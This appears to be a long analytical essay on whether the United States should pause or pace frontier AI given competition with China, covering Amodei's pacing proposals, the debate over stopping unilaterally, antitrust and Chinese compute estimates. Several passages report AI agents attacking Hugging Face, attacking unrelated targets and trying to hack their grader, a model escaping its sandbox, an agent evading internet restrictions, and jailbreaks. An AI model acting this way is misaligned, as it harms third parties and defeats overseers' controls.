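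This argument differs from the official line more than it seems to. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" assumes that the win is permanent, but Prasad and Welch say that either side can reverse a loss. In their view, falling behind for a year is dangerous only if China does something irreversible during that year. Their reasoning is strongest against a pause that is long enough for China to catch up and that everyone expects to end, because Beijing would have a limited time to act.

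But Mulder's examples also fit a country facing a rival that keeps pulling ahead. He says Japan attacked in 1941 because its leaders expected their dependence on the United States to increase. A steadily growing American lead in AI could put Beijing under the same pressure, so a bigger lead may not always be a better deterrent. All of this depends on how much AI affects Chinese decisions about Taiwan, and whether Beijing looks mainly at the present balance or at how it expects that balance to change. Prasad and Welch give historical parallels but no direct evidence about Chinese planning.

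They also say that AI could make the economic gap between the two countries grow exponentially, and that large economies win long wars. How much the gap grows depends on how long the delay lasts. If two economies start out equal and AI lets one grow at 10% a year while the other grows at 3%, the first is nearly twice as large after ten years but only 7% larger after one. A pause would therefore put a country only slightly behind economically, provided it really is short.

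Bessent has added a diplomatic version of the argument. He said in May that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September he was open to talking with China about "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). If he is right, slowing down first would give up bargaining power. This depends on China becoming more willing to negotiate as it falls further behind, and Bessent's reading of Chinese motives is only weak evidence of that. Bargaining power is also useful only to a government that wants a deal, and in November Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

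### The benefits lost to delay

Johnson mentioned medical advances among the benefits he expects from AI. If better models would lead to cures, some people those models could have saved will die during a pause. Unlike losing the lead, these deaths do not depend on what China does.

One reply is that a pause on frontier models would leave existing models available, and that hospitals and businesses have barely begun to use them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby suggests that even the race with China may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. How much would be lost by pausing therefore depends on how many of the hoped-for benefits require models that don't exist yet. A pause could still delay a cure that no current model can help find.

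The loss must also be weighed against the danger. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths in the world. A one-year delay would mean those 20 million people die. Since about 8 billion people are alive, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by a quarter of one percentage point. Leaving China aside, someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it should accept the delay, but anyone who puts the entire risk below a quarter of a point should oppose it even if China agreed to stop too.

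## The case for slowing down while keeping a lead

Some people want the United States to lengthen its lead over China, then use part of that lead to slow down and make AI safer. Dario Amodei thinks the slowdown should start now. Aschenbrenner proposed much the same thing in 2024, but he expected the leader to slow down later, once AI systems had taken over AI research.

The size of the lead limits how long the leader can wait. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and, at full speed, would need twelve months to build a dangerous system. Chinese companies would need eighteen, so the Americans could spend up to six extra months on safety and still finish first. If export controls slowed Chinese progress by a quarter, Chinese companies would need twenty-four months, and the Americans could take up to twelve extra months. Slowing China therefore gives the United States more time for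 safety work, as does stopping Chinese companies from copying or stealing American models.

### Lengthening the lead

The first half of this plan appears in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that compares two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects transformative AI. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't get the abilities they gain in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the controls still have loopholes and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

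To reach the first future, Anthropic wanted the government to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI. Chips matter most in this plan. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

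Anthropic says only that it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates America's tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, but most estimates of the actual lead are shorter. Anthropic says China is close behind partly because of talent, but mainly because of copied models and smuggled or rented chips. If Anthropic is right, closing those routes could add many months to the lead, but it would add fewer if Chinese researchers are simply making good use of the chips they have.

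A longer lead is also supposed to make safety rules easier to pass. Anthropic argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei made a similar point in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep going unless they had very strong evidence of danger. Johnson's refusal to consider a moratorium fits this argument, but he refused while the United States was ahead. A lead therefore doesn't reassure every politician, and nobody knows how large it would have to be to do so.

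### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

In its May paper, Anthropic did not ask American companies to slow down. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he wanted the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire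 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This projection is based on one serious incident and some milder ones, and assumes that alignment would not improve along with capabilities.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He writes that trying to solve alignment with that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But next year's models will teach researchers even more, and someone could use that to postpone a slowdown indefinitely. So Amodei also has to claim that next year's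 models may be too dangerous to wait for, which is why the botnet forecast matters.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Its risk reports and similar documents already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The rest of the plan needs these evaluators too, because a company can hardly rely on a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check whether the rival keeps it.

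Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law hinders this. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China's, while keeping their export controls.

Until China joins a slowdown, the size of the American lead limits how much the US can slow down. Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*. This limit is hard to reconcile with the year or two he hopes to gain. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Slowing down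 by a year would use up even a 12-month lead, and two years would require either a longer lead or China's cooperation. The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's May paper would be just enough.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the US can slow down more than these figures suggest, because its main advantage is its stock of chips, which doesn't shrink when research slows. Parrack also doubts that rushing is the fastest way to make progress. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A company moving more steadily might have lost less time. Slowing down would also give companies time to secure their models. Without better security, China could steal them and erase much of the lead overnight. The argument about setbacks is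 plausible, but it relies heavily on one company's problems in a single year.

### Five principles and a six-week delay

In November Amodei turned to legislation, listing five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole.

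The speed limit would be a waiting period. Under the proposal, which Lifland quotes, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Researchers would have that time to study the model before the company used it to help build the next one.

Amodei would also let the government block the release, and even the training or internal use, of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland accepts that power, though he expects disputes about which models are too dangerous. He would rather slow the industry by capping the compute it uses for AI research.

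The federal law would mostly set a minimum standard. States could impose stricter rules, and people harmed by a careless company could sue it even if it had complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has held back some model launches. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, when a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic also postponed pretraining (the first and usually the largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a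 race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

Lifland estimates that the delay achieves much less. In his forecasting model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. He estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay full automation by about two months. All of these are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

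The China objection is easier to answer when the delay is short. American companies lead by 6 to 12 months, so even the full two-month waiting period should leave them ahead. But Amodei wants a year or two, and a law that delayed them that long would put the whole lead at risk.

Some readers wondered whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying for six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and have other uses for the time and the computers. Another commenter replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain by scheduling. The embedded evaluators could probably settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

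Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI as well as his worry about authoritarian states. The second commenter illustrated the case against stopping alone with numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when a careful company builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, the careful company makes things worse by stopping alone. This argument works only for people who trust the company, and every company can call itself the careful one. It also leaves out a slowdown by everyone, which might raise the chance above 80% and which Amodei would prefer.

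Amodei's brief answer to the China objection in Part 2, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must balance its worries about China against safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asks Congress for three measures to tighten chip controls.

### Slowing down only in the United States

American companies could also slow down together without waiting for Beijing. The essay *America First* suggests that this might slow China too, without any treaty, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. The essay describes this as speculation and calls for measuring how much each foreign model draws on American ones. It also suggests that companies could delay the release of new capabilities while slowing their internal work much less. That would help preserve the American lead, but it would do little about recursive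 self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

The main obstacle at home is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could well qualify. Amodei wrote in September that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

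*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports their objection that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

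The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

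Some cooperation may not need an antitrust exemption. One position in the debate organised for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion. Under that approach, companies that share test results have a fairly good case, but the agreement on speed that pacing requires is harder to defend. A statutory speed limit would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies can obey the same law without agreeing on anything with each other.

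### The danger of a Chinese lead

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". China might have the best model in October and lose first place in November, or lead in robotics while trailing in military software. To dominate other countries, it would also need factories, minerals, energy and trained people. He wants to know what each ability would let China do, and for how long.

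Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and that, "even if they avoid those risks", they could dominate the democracies militarily. But his only support for the military claim in that passage is the example of AI-driven drones.

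Anthropic's May paper is more specific. Its model Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. This is the kind of concrete gap Bauschard asks for, although it might have lasted only until American companies caught up. The paper also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This test result is good evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about loss of control.

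Amodei also has critics who think he worries too little about China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who sees AI as a contest to win. Amodei's rule that the slowdown must not exceed the lead should keep China from taking the lead, but only if someone can measure the lead accurately.

The strategy looks like containment to many in China. Chinese officials and commentators have described American chip controls that way for years, and Amodei would keep the controls while asking Beijing to cooperate on safety. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that China is supposed to accept second place before negotiating. Anthropic comes close to saying this, since it thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

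A freelance policy adviser argues in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate with people who label it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Shultz accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war.

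Anthropic replies that its concern is with authoritarian governments and that it respects the Chinese people, but that is unlikely to impress the Chinese government. A better reply would be that in September 2026, while the chip controls were in force, China agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. But China gave up very little by agreeing to that, and a limit on its AI development could be a much greater sacrifice.

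### Whether the plan mainly serves Anthropic

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which is ahead of its competitors. Amodei wants the law to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so the rules would cost his company less than its competitors. He also wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says more bluntly that talk of slowing the frontier "functions like a moat".

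Karpf is particularly doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government places them in the bank and can fine it, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could send them away. He predicts that if the evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

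Part 2 answers some of this. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company, opposes any weakening of liability, and would give the government power to block Anthropic's own models. But an equal slowdown would still tend to keep Anthropic in front for longer. That is a reason not to let Anthropic decide how fast the industry should go, though it doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea, since the leading company's interests may match everyone else's.

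Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company shows that good practices are possible and competitors copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz also objects to this strategy because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, so spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the field.

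Critics also point to a promise that Anthropic withdrew. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is the unilateral restraint objection applied to rival companies instead of China. The withdrawal also supports Karpf's warning that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

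Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise to stop alone was a bad one if stopping alone makes the world less safe, and that the company delayed its next model nine months later though no rule required it to. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Amodei has also promised to stop if safe AI came to look impossible, but Anthropic alone would decide when to keep that promise. A waiting period set by law would leave less to the company's judgement.

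## The case for stopping even if China does not

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Some of his critics think the danger is already great enough to justify stopping, and that anyone whose work might kill everyone should stop whether or not their rivals do.

On this view, the United States should stop even though China might take the lead. In the autumn of 2026, however, people argued about it mainly as a question for AI companies and their employees. "If we don't build it, OpenAI will" has the same form as "if we don't build it, China will", so many, but not all, of the arguments about companies also apply to countries.

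### Alexander against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who wants a worldwide pause, named this view SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in *Against SURA*. Under his definition, which Mowshowitz reprints, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors. Countries convinced of the danger should restrict AI without waiting for others. Alexander adds that supporters of SURA have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

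He divides the alternatives into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, a fallback in case there isn't one. Vitalik Buterin, who opposes Plan C, breaks it into steps. First, the safety-minded companies race now to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They then release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

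Alexander thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on Plan C. Plan C works better if the leading companies care about alignment, and SURA would remove from the race the companies and people who care most. As Mowshowitz summarises him, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four claims: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that people who quit help bring about a pause.

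Under Plan C, as under Aschenbrenner's plan for the country, the careful side may not have much of a lead when it needs one. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) attributes a similar plan to Anthropic and expects the company to end up with less than a month to spend on safety. The main obstacle is probably other American companies rather than China. The leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors, so a careful one would run out of time when another American company caught up, well before a Chinese one did.

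### The replies

Mowshowitz replied in early November. He agrees that the world may have to rely on Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks people need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. If every careful employee followed SURA and left, Plan C would suffer. If only a few more leave and explain why, he expects the effect to be good even for Plan C, though he isn't certain.

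This reply works better for employees than for companies. A large company can lose fifty worried researchers and still have hundreds, but there are only a few companies at the frontier, so when one of the careful ones stops, the field loses a large share of its careful builders. The same is true of countries, since only two are serious contenders.

Irving objected the next day that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. He proposed a better one for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic:

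1. The company announces that it has stopped capability research. This could mean all its frontier training runs, or its small-scale capability research as well.
2. It moves the researchers to alignment and to products instead of dismissing them.
3. It invites other companies and countries to help it adapt and strengthen its definition of a pause, so that the definition gradually fits what they could do too.
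4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

Writing the first definition is much easier than negotiating a common one, because the company does it alone and can describe the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects. The company also keeps selling its products, which eases the common worry that a company stopping alone would lose its revenue and then the compute it needs for safety research. Customers would still start to leave as rivals released better models, so a company couldn't pause this way for years.

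A company needs much less confidence that its rivals will join a pause if it can resume when they don't. Suppose again that AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does, and that a general pause would raise the chance to 90%. The careful company should stop for good only if it sees at least a two-in-three chance that the others will join. If it would instead resume after a few months if nobody joined, having lost only enough ground to lower the chance from 80% to 78%, it would need only a one-in-six chance. The 90% and 78% are purely illustrative, but being able to resume always reduces the confidence a company needs in its rivals.

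A rival that doesn't believe in the danger can gain a few months on the company by waiting for it to start again. Irving's plan is more likely to work on rivals who would like to slow down but fear that others would overtake them. Some such rivals may exist, since the heads of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's call for pacing in September. But they gave up nothing by agreeing, and none of them runs a Chinese company.

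Buterin replied at the end of November with an argument drawn from Alexander's own earlier essays. In the 2010s Alexander had urged people to rely on methods that work better for whoever is right, such as logical debate. Violence works equally well for both sides, so even people who are sure they are right should be wary of it. Buterin thinks Plan C has the same defect, because anyone who considers themselves the good side can follow it. A Chinese developer could use almost the same words to justify racing against the Americans.

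He is right that Plan C offers no protection against people who are mistaken about their own virtue. But if everyone who thought AI might kill people followed SURA and stopped building it, the people who didn't think so would carry on. SURA may be a fine rule for everyone to follow, but the people most likely to follow it are the ones Alexander would most want to keep working on AI.

In his answer to Buterin, which Pace quotes, Alexander says that a side that has tried hard for a bargain and failed has no duty to surrender. He considers war evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to give up, or good people to desert its army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but doesn't think any country should scrap all of its own while its enemies keep theirs.

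On December 3, Pace offered comparisons he thinks are closer. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A group of citizens responds by arming itself to do so first, planning to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had disrupted the cartels' plot should reward the citizens or arrest them as well. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would destroy all crops and end humanity. One country is secretly building enough weapons to threaten this, and another is racing to gain that ability first.

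The two men's examples differ in whether the better side could cause the disaster itself. Ukraine can defend itself without risking human extinction, and a nuclear weapon can deter an enemy without anyone firing it. But a company that trains a superintelligence takes the risk as soon as it succeeds. How much a company's care reduces that risk is a technical question that we can't answer by analogy. If care makes a big difference, Alexander's comparisons fit better. Pace's fit better if a careful company's AI would be nearly as dangerous as anyone else's.

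### What stopping would achieve

One argument for stopping alone is that it slows the whole field, though how much depends on who stops. If the leading company stops and the others continue at the same speed, the next milestone is delayed by roughly the company's lead, usually a few months. If every American company stopped, the delay would be roughly the American lead over China, or longer if Chinese companies then had less to copy. If only the second-place company stopped, it might delay the frontier only by easing the pressure on the leader.

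Rivals might also speed up by hiring the company's researchers, winning its customers or renting the chips it no longer needed. Irving's plan at least gives the researchers other work to do. But once rivals catch up, a less careful developer may be in the lead. Anthropic warned in June that unilateral slowdowns could make the world less safe overall in this way, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

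Whether a few months are worth that depends on what people do with them. Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but he accepts that the particular restraints available may not be worth their trade-offs. A few months would be valuable if researchers were close to a solution or governments were close to an agreement. Otherwise, the delay would mostly postpone the same danger and shift control of it to others.

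In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) writes that people worry far too much about stopping AI for too long. She compares them to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as useful as people say, nobody is likely to forget about it. This is a good reply to the fear that a pause would become permanent, but it is less useful against the China objection, because a country that stops alone could give up the benefits of AI and still face dangerous AI built elsewhere.

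Stopping would also be evidence that the danger is real, which may be a better argument for it. People can easily doubt a company that warns of extinction while building the technology it warns about, as Trump's officials did when the companies asked for an antitrust exemption. A company that gave up its lead just before selling shares to the public would be harder to dismiss. The evidence would be strongest if the leader stopped, because people would suspect a company that was already losing of making excuses.

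Employees can also provide this kind of evidence by giving up well-paid jobs, and Mowshowitz has no doubt that resigning and raising the alarm works. But such evidence is convincing only if it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic's six-week delay didn't persuade readers who suspected that it suited the company's schedule. A long halt that outsiders could check would be more convincing, but it would also put whoever halted at a greater disadvantage if nobody followed.

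An American halt would also need to convince Chinese officials that the fear behind it was real. Lifland hopes that a pause would show China that the United States is serious. Chinese officials might instead conclude that American companies had run into technical trouble, or that Washington was trying to talk China out of catching up. If they believed the fear was real, China might stop too, and it would matter much less who leads. Otherwise, the United States would have given up some of its lead in exchange for nothing but time.

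### "If we don't, they will"

Some people think taking part is wrong even if stopping achieves nothing. Mowshowitz comes close to this view, although he isn't a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results). The usual defence of taking part is that someone worse will do the work if careful people refuse. Philosophers debated the same defence of weapons research in the 1970s.

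Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) tells the story of George, a chemist with small children who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

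If only results count, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought George could rightly refuse. He held that people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for what others do if they refuse. Under a theory that ignores this, George would have to set aside the convictions he has built his life on whenever someone else's plans made it useful. A researcher who stays at a careful AI company because a less careful person would take the job is in much the same position as George.

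Williams also described Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, though he found this less obvious than a utilitarian would. Supporters of Plan C can say that a careful AI company is more like Jim than George, because a great many people could die if it refuses. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses and can be fairly sure what will happen if he accepts, while a company that builds superintelligence to save people from somebody else's doesn't know what would happen in either case.

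Personal integrity is also a weaker argument for a country than for a chemist. George and his family bear most of the consequences of his refusal, whereas a president who refused to build AI for reasons of conscience would impose the consequences on every American. Building it would also put Americans at risk, along with people in other countries who never voted for the president. A government therefore needs to justify either choice to the people it affects, and it can't do that just by appealing to its own integrity.

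Jonathan Glover was more willing to judge by results. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he separated the excuse that someone else will do the work from the excuse that one person's share is too small to matter. He tested the second excuse by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat a hundred beans each. If each bandit takes one person's lunch, each has plainly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that people should count their fraction of a harm even if it is too small to notice, and by that reasoning an engineer who brings dangerous AI forward by an hour should count that hour.

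The excuse that someone else will build a dangerous system works only if it is true. In AI it is often only half true, because other companies probably would build the system, but later. Every developer can also use the excuse at the same time. OpenAI can point to Anthropic, Anthropic can point to OpenAI, and both can point to China. Each may be right about the others, and together they build something that they all say is dangerous. That is a good reason to want a mutual pause, which Alexander already wants, but it doesn't settle what a company should do when the others refuse.

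### The pauses of 2026

Several companies stopped some of their work in 2026, though none did what Irving proposes. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to an Anthropic statement summarised in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

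The government cited national security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Siddiqui attributes the order to a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, which let users search software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models had it too. At the beginning of July, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls without ever explaining them. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the models were unavailable for twenty days, after which the government restricted OpenAI's models as well.

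The order restricted access to finished models, and a company can lose customers for three weeks without giving up any research, so it is little evidence about a halt in development. It is mild evidence against the claim that restrictions never end, since this one ended quickly.

OpenAI's pauses came closer to a real halt. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment. In September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. That pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. According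 to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

These pauses show that a company can stop twice within two months despite intense competition. But OpenAI stopped to repair its own safeguards and didn't make resuming depend on what others did, so its rivals had no particular reason to join.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run in November seems to be the closest a rival has come to following. Amodei writes that no safety incident prompted the delay and presents it as a matter of Anthropic's own standards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by echoing his call for guardrails. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If so, the two companies slowed by similar amounts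 without any agreement, and neither found out how much a company loses by stopping while the other keeps going.

The pauses provide even less evidence about China. Eleven days is less than a tenth of a six-month lead, too short a time for a Chinese company to overtake anyone or for Beijing to need to respond. To test Irving's plan, a leading company would have to stop for months, say from the start that it was inviting others to join, and publish a definition of the pause that its rivals could adopt.

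## China's shortage of computing power and what restraint would cost

Amodei and Parrack both think the United States is far enough ahead of China to slow down somewhat. Parrack's main reason is that American companies have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, and export controls make it hard for China to catch up. A testing law would use up almost none of this advantage. The effect of pacing or a pause on this advantage is harder to work out, because a company that has agreed not to use its chips for research benefits less from having more of them.

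### How much compute China has

Nobody outside China knows exactly how much computing power the country has. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the verified figures as lower bounds because Chinese data on computing are opaque. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a researcher tried to add up every chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented by early 2026, and reached a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

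| Source of the compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

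A colleague's separate estimate, based on the compute needed to train and run China's models, came to nearly the same total. This supports the total, but the smuggling and rental figures are still partly guesswork. The estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. A Chinese official also said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

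In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, which Dan Wang also gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack uses nine to one, and Alexander used ten to one in 2025. Epoch AI's figures count chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents doesn't count as Chinese.

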